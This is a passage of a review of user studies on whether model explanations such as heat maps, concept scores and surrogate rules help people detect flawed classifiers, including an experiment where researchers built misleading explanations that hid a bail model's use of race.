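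Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations for up to six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each. Each version of the test had 100 workers, and in every version they were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. They did best when the software chose documents whose explanations covered many different important words.

Lay people can therefore recognise a shortcut when it appears in the display as a word plainly unrelated to the subject. But the workers had an easier job than most reviewers, because they knew that one of the two classifiers was better and could compare the two sets of explanations. The hospital's reviewer usually has one model and no better version to compare it with.

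### Dogs on the wrong backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, added the sound model that the husky experiment lacked. They recruited 54 people through a North American university's mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They judged a neural network that sorted dogs into ten breeds, in five conditions:

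- a sound model;
- a model that learned each breed against its own background, such as Chihuahuas against blue sky and Great Pyrenees in snow;
- a model that learned from random labels;
- a model whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values;
- the sound model, applied to breeds it had never seen.

Participants saw photos, the model's outputs and heat maps from three attribution methods. "Gradient" maps show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the photo, and Integrated Gradients adds them up as the photo fades in from a blank image. Participants rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason. The median ratings for three of the conditions were:

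| Heat maps | Sound model | Model that relies on backgrounds | Model trained on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants were uncertain about the background model and did not convincingly reject it. This understates how well two of the three methods worked. With Gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the background model's median rating was two points lower than the sound model's. With Integrated Gradients, participants did not tell the two models apart, and the background model's mean rating was slightly higher (3.05, compared with 2.81).

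The participants' reasons help explain the pattern. For the models with random labels or a reset layer, and for the unfamiliar breeds, they relied mainly on the outputs, which were visibly wrong. The background model's outputs were not visibly wrong, because the researchers tested it on dogs in front of the backgrounds it had learned. The heat maps were therefore the main clue to its flaw. With each method, most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

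Why they did so is unclear. An odd heat map can result from a bad model or a bad map, and participants had no way to check which. The maps were probably good enough in this case. In a separate test without participants, the team trained a network on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, and the heat maps did highlight the backgrounds.

The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show how much of the drop in ratings the heat maps caused. Participants might have noticed from the photos alone that every Chihuahua had the same sky behind it. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely on a model's outputs mainly when they can judge whether those outputs are right, as with familiar dogs. Most people can't tell whether a model has read an X-ray correctly.

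### Known and unknown cues

In both studies, participants could see the cue in the photos. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked what explanations can do for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

The three planted cues were a tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The models sorted hand X-rays by the patient's stage of development (one of five), graded arthritis on knee X-rays, and identified ten dog breeds in photos. Each cue pointed to one class. The tag, for example, appeared on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

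Before testing any explanation, the team had to confirm that each model used its cue. They defined a "spurious score" for this purpose. It starts from images that lack the cue and that the model assigns to some other class:

spurious score = (number that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added) / (number of images tested)

If a model's prediction switches to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 hand X-rays when the researchers paste on the tag, its score is 0.9. They counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The experiments therefore leave out intermediate cases, such as a model that switches on half the images, although a hospital might well want to know about those too.

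The team then compared pairs of heat maps using three measures, each of which gives identical maps a score of 1. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

- **Known cue.** How closely does the flawed model's map of an image with the cue match an ideal map that marks only the cue? A high score is good.
- **Unknown cue.** For an image without the cue, how similar are the maps from the flawed and sound models? A high score is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a reviewer.
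- **False alarm.** For an image with the cue, how similar are the maps from the sound and flawed models? A high score is bad, because the sound model would look flawed.

The table shows the scores on hand X-rays for Gradient maps and Guided Backprop, a variant that keeps only positive contributions when tracing an output back through the network.

| Measure | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided Backprop, tag | Guided Backprop, blur |
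|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The heat maps picked out the tag but not the blur. A heat map shows only where the model found something, so a reader who sees a highlighted background can't tell whether the model used its blur, its colour or an object in it. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that highlighting patches could never explain a classifier that calls every sepia-toned photo "retro".

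Guided Backprop was the best method at marking a known tag, but also the most prone to false alarms. In the dog photos, false alarms were so common that a highlighted tag was almost worthless as evidence that the model used it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each model's maps of tagged photos with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Gradient's maps scored 0.76 for the sound model and 0.71 for the flawed one, so they marked the tag about equally well whether or not the model used it.

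For unknown cues, a score of 0.37 means that the two models' maps looked fairly different. That difference doesn't help a reviewer find the cue, because the reviewer has only one of the two maps, and a difference on an untagged X-ray doesn't point to a tag.

The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. To test the tag, the user collects X-rays that have one. The software finds the direction in the model's internal states that separates these X-rays from others, then calculates how much a move in that direction raises the score for "pre-puberty". TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. However, it tests only the concepts that the user defines, and scores for the wrist and finger joints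 did not reveal that the model used a tag.

The remaining method, influence functions, ranks training images by how much they affected one output. If a tagged X-ray brings up mostly tagged training images, the reviewer has a good clue, but she has to choose a tagged X-ray first. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. This share went up in the flawed models, so the check could falsely reassure her.

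Software can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments and testing each one. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The methods therefore work best when the reviewer already suspects the tag, but she can then test for it without them by pasting it onto a few hundred X-rays and counting how many outputs change. The researchers used this test to establish that the model was flawed, and DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps follow the same logic. An explanation of a known cue is still useful if she can't run the model herself or can't edit its inputs realistically. But explanations would be most valuable for revealing a cue that nobody had thought of, and all three kinds did badly at that.

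### What 200 people did with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The group included 30 machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners, while 52 people had no familiarity with the field. They judged dog-breed classifiers, not X-ray models. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive an explicit warning about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Participants saw either the outputs alone or the outputs with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for deployment. The medians were:

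| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the flawed model. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it.

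The other explanations still had an effect. Among participants without a warning, the flawed model's median rating was 4 with outputs alone and 3 with each kind of explanation, and the paper marks all three of those results as statistically significant. Explanations moved people from leaning towards approval to the middle of the scale. It is hard to say what a middling rating would lead to in practice, since one reviewer might ask for further tests and another might let the model through.

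People who saw heat maps or concept scores, and got no warning, rated the sound model 4 and the flawed one 3. People who saw ranked training images rated both models 3, so those images made them more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart.

They also suggest a different reading of the TCAV result. The gap between the sound and flawed models was one point with or without a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, taking the flawed model from 3 to 2. It may have made people who saw concept scores stricter about both models but no better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

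Warning people did not help when they lacked a suitable tool. Those who were warned but saw only the models' outputs gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 and the sound model a median of 3. Among people who saw heat maps, the warning changed neither median.

Most of these participants probably knew no more about dogs than the average person, and none of them faced a real decision. Experiments that show clinicians deliberately biased models are closer to the hospital's situation, although the clinicians usually diagnose a patient rather than decide whether to deploy the model.

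### Why the 2016 and 2022 results differ

After seeing LIME explanations of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, 25 of 27 students identified snow in the background as a feature it might be using. In another experiment six years later, most groups were undecided about a flawed model after seeing explanations. The two experiments differ in at least five ways.

In the 2016 experiment, the snow was easy to see and filled much of the background in the wolf photos. The researchers picked the ten photos by hand and included two misclassified ones that exposed the pattern. The students had all studied machine learning at graduate level, and one question asked how the classifier told the animals apart, which gave them a reason to look for a cue. The 2016 experiment compared the same people before and after, whereas the 2022 one had a control group and random assignment. The main 2016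 result is the number of people who named the cue, while the 2022 results are ratings for deployment.

The 2016 and 2022 results differ less when both are measured by people's decisions about the model. In the 2016 study, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell by 7 after they saw explanations, from 10 to 3, while the number who named the snow rose by 13. The effect on trust was smaller because most of the students (17 of 27) already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. In the 2022 study, explanations also made people less willing to recommend the flawed model, but not enough for them to reject it.

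The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so their results don't show how much each difference contributed. Only the warning was randomly assigned within one study, and people with heat maps did not reject the flawed model even when warned. A warning alone therefore can't explain the husky result. The visible cue, the hand-picked photos and the leading question are more likely causes, and a reviewer who inspects a new model has none of these advantages.

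### Information that people do not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown cues, but people often can't see it. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier, which receives an explanation and guesses whether the model that produced it is flawed.

The Explainer Divergence Score is a detector's accuracy at telling flawed models from sound ones by their explanations, where 50% is guessing. For each of three cues, researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple images of shapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. They trained the detector on labelled explanations of 70 flawed and 70 sound models, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

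The score has a basis in information theory. An ideal detector's average error, measured in bits, equals one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the distributions of explanations from flawed and sound models are. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The detectors were usually not accurate enough for this relationship to hold, so the team reported plain accuracy.

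The detector identified flawed models from their heat maps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy on images of three-dimensional shapes, depending on the cue, and 71.7% to 83.1% accuracy on images of flat shapes. Across the two sets, its accuracy was 67.5% to 88.7% with influential training images and 56.9% to 74.4% with concept-based explanations.

For the three-dimensional shapes, the flawed model could be identified at least 98% of the time even from heat maps of images that had no cue and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues say that these maps contained no obvious sign that a person could use. For the flat shapes, accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%.

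They also criticised the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. Heat maps of pure random noise got a known-cue score of 0.965, compared with 1.000 for a perfect explanation, and an unknown-cue score of 0.996, compared with 0.991. On these images, the measures barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The problem may be milder on X-rays and photos, since Adebayo and colleagues estimated that two unrelated natural images score below 0.005. Still, this result is a good reason not to read much into small differences between scores.

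The detector's success is weaker evidence about unknown cues than the paper's title suggests. The test models were new to the detector, but it was trained on 70 others with the same cue, planted in the same way in the same kind of images, with labels showing which ones were flawed. The hospital's reviewer has only one model. To build a similar training set, she would have to know which cue to plant, in which case she could test for it directly. A more convincing experiment would train the detector on models with squares and stripes and test it on models with noise.

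The experiment also had no human participants, so the claim that people can't see the information rests on the researchers' own inspection of the maps. The experiment does show that a flawed model's heat maps can differ systematically from a sound model's, even on images unrelated to the cue. When people fail to notice a flaw, the explanation may therefore still contain traces of it, which better software might reveal.

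### When the explanation gives the answer away

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether people would do better with clearer heat maps, using maps designed to reveal the answer. The planted flaw was mislabeled training data rather than a spurious correlation. Two models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but every "bus or train" photo in one model's training data showed a car, van or truck, so that model was in effect a car detector.

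The team recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants studied 32 example photos with both models' outputs, then answered questions about which model would do better, mostly on particular photos. One group saw no explanations. The others saw SmoothGrad maps, maps from another common method, GradCAM, or artificial "oracle" maps. When a model's output was "present", its oracle map highlighted a vehicle, if there was one, and when the output was "absent", the map highlighted some other object. If the two models agreed, the more confident one got the brighter map. Anyone who worked out these rules could answer every question about a particular photo. Some groups saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test questions.

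| Maps | Correct, maps with examples only | Correct, maps with test questions too |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without explanations got 67.8% right. No group differed significantly from that figure after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. With only about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of eight points, so it doesn't show that oracle maps are useless. But people shown these maps, which gave the answers in a simple code, still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

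In their written descriptions of the models, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six people without maps. This knowledge did not clearly improve their choices. Im and colleagues suggest that others had noticed the problem too, but did not see it as a key feature of the model.

In a further task, participants predicted whether a model's output would change after the researchers blurred part of a photo. The blurred photo is a simple counterfactual image, a real case altered to show what the model would do if something were different. One easy pattern was that an output of "absent" never changed. Five of the six people without maps described it, compared with only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. The maps seem to have drawn attention to the details of each photo and away from the pattern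 across them. Accuracy was low in every group, at 56.9% without maps and 68.1% in the best group, and again no difference was significant.

### Cues with names

Words may work better than heat maps, as they did for the crowd workers who compared text classifiers. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested this approach with concept bottleneck models. This type of image model scores an image on a set of concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and then calculates its output from those scores alone. A reviewer can read the concepts and delete any that should not count.

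Six users each reviewed four models, two of which classified birds as water birds or land birds in photos where the background was a false cue. One type of model had 10 to 30 named concepts. The other had 100 to 200 unnamed concepts, each shown to users as ten image patches. Users were told to select the spurious concepts. The researchers then removed those concepts, retrained the model with a method that uses the feedback to weaken the link between background and label, and measured accuracy on the subgroup where the model did worst.

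For the bird model with named concepts, that accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9% on average, although results varied widely between sessions. For the bird model with image patches, it rose from 71.9% to 79.4%. The other two models, trained on a different set of photos, each gained about five points. The users must therefore have marked concepts that mattered, but accuracy after retraining measures this only indirectly, because it also depends on how well the retraining works. A language model that reviewed the lists of named concepts produced similar gains.

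This result fits the 2022 finding that people reject a flawed model when they have both a warning and a concept-based display. This study used newer models but didn't repeat the harder test from 2022, because every user knew there were spurious concepts to find. Users could also find a spurious cue only if it was on the model's list of concepts. If the list includes "beach" and "forest" but nothing for image blur, users can't tell from it that the model relies on blur.

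Finding the cue was also not enough to fix the model. When the researchers deleted the marked concepts from the bird model with named concepts without changing anything else, accuracy on its worst subgroup fell from 25.8% to 13.9%. When they retrained it in the ordinary way on the same photos, it relied on other background concepts instead, including "water" and "bamboo".

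## Experiments on what makes people trust an explanation

In most of the planted-flaw experiments, participants who saw an odd heat map had no way to tell whether the model or the map was flawed. An explanation can also make a flawed model look sound. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built explanations that did this and counted how many people they persuaded.

### Leaving race out of the explanation

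After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home on bail or waits in jail for the trial. A classifier can help the judge by labelling defendants "risky" or "not risky". Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 defendants whom several state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features, including age, race, housing and past arrests.

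The participants were 47 law students. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with it. They first marked which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier jail stays and earlier failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the defendant's record of jail and missed court dates. It was right for 83.28% of held-out defendants. One of its rules labelled African American men who did not pay rent "risky". The model was a set of nested IF-THEN rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and find out whether they would accept its logic.

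To explain the model, they adapted a program called MUSE, which picks rules from a long list of candidates to balance fidelity against readability. They deleted every candidate rule that mentioned a feature they wanted to hide, and rewarded the program for including each feature they wanted to show. This produced three surrogates with almost the same fidelity.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one surrogate, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

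| Display | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the approved features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All the participants judged the same model. Most rejected it if they saw race and gender in the rules and accepted it if they did not, and their written reasons fit this pattern. They evidently relied on the explanation even though the instructions had warned them that it showed correlations, not causes.

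Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% and 10% probably represent one person each. The paper reports that the most misleading surrogate made people 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but one more "yes" from the group that saw the model itself would have halved that ratio. Still, a difference between about one person in ten and seven or more in ten is hard to attribute to chance.

As with the shadow rule and the tag rule, a surrogate can match the model without mentioning race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that its fidelity can even be perfect if a permitted feature and a prohibited one have the same value for every person. Real data are messier, so they also prove a limit on how much fidelity the disguise can cost. It depends on three quantities:

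- d, the share of cases in which the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the model;
- r, the share in which the best complex model with an acceptable choice of features disagrees with the original model;
- a, the fidelity lost when a readable surrogate of that second model has to keep to the acceptable features too.

There is then a surrogate that uses only acceptable features and disagrees with the original model in at most d + 2r + a of cases. If d is 2%, r is 1% and a is 0.5% (invented figures), the two disagree in at most 4.5% of cases, so someone could hide the prohibited features and still report a fidelity of at least 95.5%. A developer could get the same result without bad intent by removing race from the surrogate's data because it is sensitive.

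The law students' answers were reasonable given what they saw. A model that ignored race could have produced the same rules, so the students could not have distinguished the two from the display. The study shows that people approved a model they would have rejected had they known how it worked. It did not include a model that ignored race, so it does not show how much more readily they would have approved one.

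The remaining six students could query the surrogate. If they asked how the model treated defendants of different races, for example, MUSE would return rules arranged by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and bail suits this remedy because race is an obvious thing to ask about, whereas a reviewer of a pneumonia classifier might never think to ask about a metal token in the corner of the image.

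### Heat maps with a score attached

The law students had no sign that the explanation might be misleading. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) gave people such a sign, a score beside each heat map for how well the map represented the model.

They called this the F-score (unrelated to the accuracy measure of the same name). Like LIME, it treats the explanation as a surrogate for the classifier near one image. The score is the share of slightly altered copies of that image for which the surrogate and the classifier give the same or nearly the same output. It measures fidelity within a small region, although Han and colleagues describe it as a measure of faithfulness. A score of 0.05 is therefore strong evidence against a heat map, while 0.95 is weaker evidence for it. The surrogates that misled the law students also had very high fidelity.

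The participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. To recruit the doctors, the researchers wrote to everyone listed at an eye and ear hospital in Massachusetts and to the radiologists at a large general hospital there. Both groups did three tasks that differed in which participants knew the subject.

| Task | Students | Doctors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female monarch butterfly | Taught the difference | Not taught | Positive control: the groups should differ |
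| Monarch or viceroy butterfly | Taught the difference | Taught the difference | Negative control: the groups should not differ |
| Pneumonia or collapsed lung on a chest X-ray | Not taught | Knew it from medical school | Main test |

Few people can tell monarch and viceroy butterflies apart, but anyone can learn to in a minute, so the researchers could turn either group of participants into experts or leave them as laypeople. Viceroys have a line across the hindwing that monarchs lack. Male monarchs have a black spot on each hindwing and thinner veins than females.

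Participants imagined that a company or a regulator had hired them to help decide which models to recommend. In each task they saw four images. They classified each one themselves, then saw a heat map with its score and rated the model. The researchers coded the ratings from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Two of the heat maps highlighted the right part of the image and two highlighted an irrelevant part, and each pair had one high score and one low score. Participants read that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate, so they had no reason to prefer one model to another on accuracy.

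The table gives the average change in a person's rating when one thing about the explanation changed. An asterisk marks the results that Han and colleagues count as statistically significant.

| What changed | Doctors, butterfly sex (not taught) | Students, butterfly sex (taught) | Students, X-rays (not taught) | Doctors, X-rays (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map looked right instead of wrong, score high | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
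| Map looked right instead of wrong, score low | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| Score high instead of low, map looked right | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Score high instead of low, map looked wrong | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

People who knew the subject trusted a model more when its heat map aligned with what they knew, whether they were doctors looking at X-rays or students who had just learned about butterflies. When the same students moved on to X-rays, where they couldn't judge the map, alignment made almost no difference. So the effect seems to come from knowing the subject, not from being a doctor. In the negative control, where everyone had been taught, the two groups did not differ significantly, as the researchers had expected. Alignment changed ratings there by 0.95 to 1.63 points, and the score changed them by at most 0.3.

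There is much less evidence for the paper's other main claim, that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Only one of the table's four results for laypeople is significant, and it is for the butterflies. On the X-rays, the students' ratings hardly varied with the faithfulness score.

The researchers also misreport their significance threshold. They lowered it to account for running 36 tests, and give it as 0.05 divided by 36, or 0.0001. The correct result is about 0.0014, and their asterisks mark significance by this larger figure. With a threshold of 0.0001, five of the eight results for experts and alignment would still be significant, but the single result for laypeople would not.

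### What the two groups should have concluded

Han and colleagues argue that a user should establish that an explanation is faithful before interpreting it, and that laypeople did this correctly while experts did not. The first half of that is right. Taking the displayed score at face value, the four kinds of heat map mean the following for someone who has to approve a model:

| | Map highlights the right area | Map highlights the wrong area |
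|---|---|---|
| High score | Some evidence that the model uses a sensible feature | A warning that the model may rely on a shortcut |
| Low score | No evidence about the model, and a flaw may be hidden | No evidence about the model |

What the map highlights should therefore matter a lot when the score is high and not at all when it is low. For doctors judging X-rays, it made a difference of 1.81 points when the score was high and 1.11 when it was low, so they discounted the untrustworthy maps, but far too little. The other three expert groups (the taught students in one butterfly task and both groups in the other) showed the same tendency, although the researchers did not test the difference.

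The doctors still gave the score some weight. When an X-ray map looked right, a high score raised their rating by 0.82 points. The p-value (the chance of a result at least that large if the score had no effect) was 0.0026, which would be significant in a study with one test but narrowly missed the stricter threshold used here.

The 1.11 points are worrying for an audit. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's token, but a poor explanation method produces a map centred on the lungs, shown with a score of 0.05. A radiologist who still credits the model with looking at the lungs would miss the flaw because of the bad explanation. It is less clear whether doctors are worse at this than students. On average, doctors rated the models with right-looking, low-scoring X-ray maps 0.91 points higher than students did, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

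It is harder to agree that the laypeople responded correctly. The score rates the explanation, and a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust in the model. The only significant lay result was that doctors who couldn't tell male and female monarchs apart rated a model 0.8 points higher when a map of the wrong area had a high score instead of a low one, even though a high-scoring map of the wrong area exposes a flaw in the model. The doctors couldn't know that the area was wrong, but they also couldn't know that it was right, so the high score gave them no reason to favour the model and a neutral rating would have been sensible.

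The ML practitioners and the radiologists each lacked something the other group could have supplied. An ML practitioner could discard the maps with low scores before a radiologist sees any, and the radiologist could then judge the rest by what they highlight. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, but it would keep radiologists from trusting an explanation that the software had already marked as unreliable. It would not help with misleading explanations that have high scores.

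Participants also described how they had decided. Several students said they used the score where they couldn't judge the map. The doctors mostly wrote about whether the map covered the relevant anatomy, and one said the heat map mattered more "than any F value stats".

Han and colleagues asked what other information people would find useful, but they do not report the answers. They also asked whether people would prefer a more accurate or a more interpretable model in medicine. Of the 22 students, seven chose accuracy, eight chose interpretability and seven said "it depends". Of the 21 doctors who answered, six chose accuracy, three chose interpretability and 12 said "it depends". The two groups did not differ significantly. Doctors who answered "it depends" said that accuracy matters more in some clinical situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited, and that a display should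 show how confident the model is in its prediction. Students who gave this answer made the same points and added that some problems raise more ethical concerns than others.

### How far the result goes

The experiment used no models. The researchers drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator and made up the scores, which let them vary one thing at a time but also made the choice unusually clear. A real map of a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung, some of the shoulder and a patch of background, and its score may well be 0.6. A radiologist might pay more attention to the score if the map were harder to read, or less if the score were inconclusive.

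Each combination of map and score appeared only once per task, so a single map that looked odd for some other reason could have affected the result. This is less likely for alignment, because the same pattern appeared in three tasks. The doctors had years of practice in reading X-rays, but they first saw the F-score in the study's introduction and had only a few minutes to learn it. They may have ignored it because they did not know how to use it. If so, they would need better training in what the score means, which Han and colleagues recommend along with simpler measures of faithfulness.

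According to the paper, the main tests kept experts only if they had classified all four images correctly, and laypeople only if they had got all four wrong. Each image had two possible answers, so someone guessing had a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong. Yet the published statistics for doctors judging the sex of butterflies fit a group that included 20 of the 22, so the actual rule was probably looser than the stated one. Some of the "laypeople" may have known or worked out part of the answer.

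The bail experiment used a different kind of explanation and also supports the finding about experts. Its law students accepted or rejected a model according to whether the explanation contained the features they thought it should. Both studies are small. Together they give good evidence that an explanation's agreement with domain knowledge strongly influences people who have that knowledge, but weaker evidence that a number on the screen will counteract this influence.

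### Reading in what the explanation leaves out

Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who infers too much from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, recruited online, 79% of whom said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as glucose level and body mass index. The researchers chose these models because they are simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding would come from the reader.

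Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- **Decision surface:** a coloured chart of how one person's result would change if two of the measurements changed.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving a small change that would alter one person's result.
- **The model itself:** the tree, or the equation with its weights.

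For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". For example, the second statement below a bar chart of feature importance might be that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much the model relies on each feature, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

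| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients and the 39% it reports for counterfactuals.) Random guessing among the three answers would be correct a third of the time. With three of the four explanations, people did worse than that on the second statement, so the explanations seem to have drawn them towards a definite answer.

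Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they most readily misread. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, because people found counterfactuals harder to understand than the two charts but were significantly better at recognising what counterfactuals left out. But the model itself was also hard to understand, and people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the charts. Some of the differences may also come from wording, since each explanation had its own pair of statements, although the researchers tried to make the statements equally difficult.

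The pattern holds across explanations but not across participants. How well participants scored on what the explanations stated was unrelated to how well they recognised what the explanations left out. Someone who can read a chart correctly may therefore still not know what it omits.

People who were right about the first kind of statement were more confident than those who were wrong, but on the second kind, the people who were wrong were more confident. This difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself.

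The software chose the two measurements on the decision surface chart at random from those the model used, but many participants accepted that they must be the two most important. A hospital reviewer could make the same mistake with a vendor's demonstration, where someone has to choose which features to show. With decision trees, people tended to assume that the feature in the top question mattered most, though it doesn't always.

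A 2025 pilot of LIMEtree, a variant of LIME, found a similar gap between ease and understanding. LIME explains each class separately, whereas LIMEtree fits one decision tree that covers several classes. Eight people used both on pictures of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. They then answered questions about how one object affected the model's confidence in another, for example whether the cat's presence made it more confident that there was a dog.

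All eight participants rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand difficult or very difficult. Yet they answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. Six of them had a background in machine learning, so the problem was not limited to beginners. Eight participants are too few to establish how large the gap is, and the questions were about relations between classes, which LIME users have to piece together from separate displays. Still, the result shows why asking people whether an explanation was easy to use is a poor way to test whether it worked.

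### Stated trust, reliance and well-placed trust

The studies above use "trust" to mean different things. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) draw on psychology to separate several of them. They define trust as an attitude, trustworthiness as the property of a system that would justify trusting it, and reliance as a decision or action that takes the system's output into account. A radiologist may trust a classifier but still overrule it on a particular patient, or distrust it but follow it because she is short of time.

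People "overtrust" a system when they rely on it but shouldn't, and "disuse" it when they should rely on it but don't. Approving a flawed classifier would be overtrust on the hospital's part, and rejecting a sound one would be disuse. Trust is appropriate, or "calibrated", when it matches how good the system is.

An explanation can improve calibration while lowering trust. If approval of sound models stays at 60% and approval of flawed ones falls from 60% to 20%, people trust the models less on average but are better at telling which ones are sound.

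Many studies assume that a good explanation increases trust. By that standard, the best explanation in the bail experiment was the surrogate that hid race and gender and mentioned the approved features. It raised trust from 9.1% to 88% in a model that most people rejected once they saw how it worked. Visser and colleagues say the evidence on whether explanations increase trust is mixed, and one reason may be that some explanations reveal real problems.

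None of the experiments in this section measures calibrated trust in full. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested one flawed model and no sound one. Han and colleagues used no models, so they could compare ratings only with what a map and its score implied. Xuan and colleagues tested what people understood but did not ask them to approve anything. The planted-flaw experiments that included both a sound and a flawed model come closer, although most asked for a rating on a scale instead of a decision with consequences.

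Visser and colleagues use an account of trust from research on organisations, in which a person who trusts must be vulnerable to the other party and take some risk. A law student who ticks "yes" in an online survey about bail takes no such risk. If her answer could keep a real defendant in jail, she might be more careful, or she might defer to the model for fear of being blamed for overruling it.

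A single scale may also be the wrong way to measure trust. Some psychologists treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes, so that a person can have a lot of both. A radiologist might expect a classifier to catch pneumonias that she would miss, but also suspect that it will fail on images from a portable scanner. She could approve it on condition that someone checks those images. On a scale from "reject" to "recommend", she would probably choose the middle, just like a colleague who had no opinion. Several median ratings in the experiment with 200 people and dog-breed classifiers were in the middle, and they could reflect either mixed views or no opinion. Visser and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust separately but acknowledge that few studies have tested this view.

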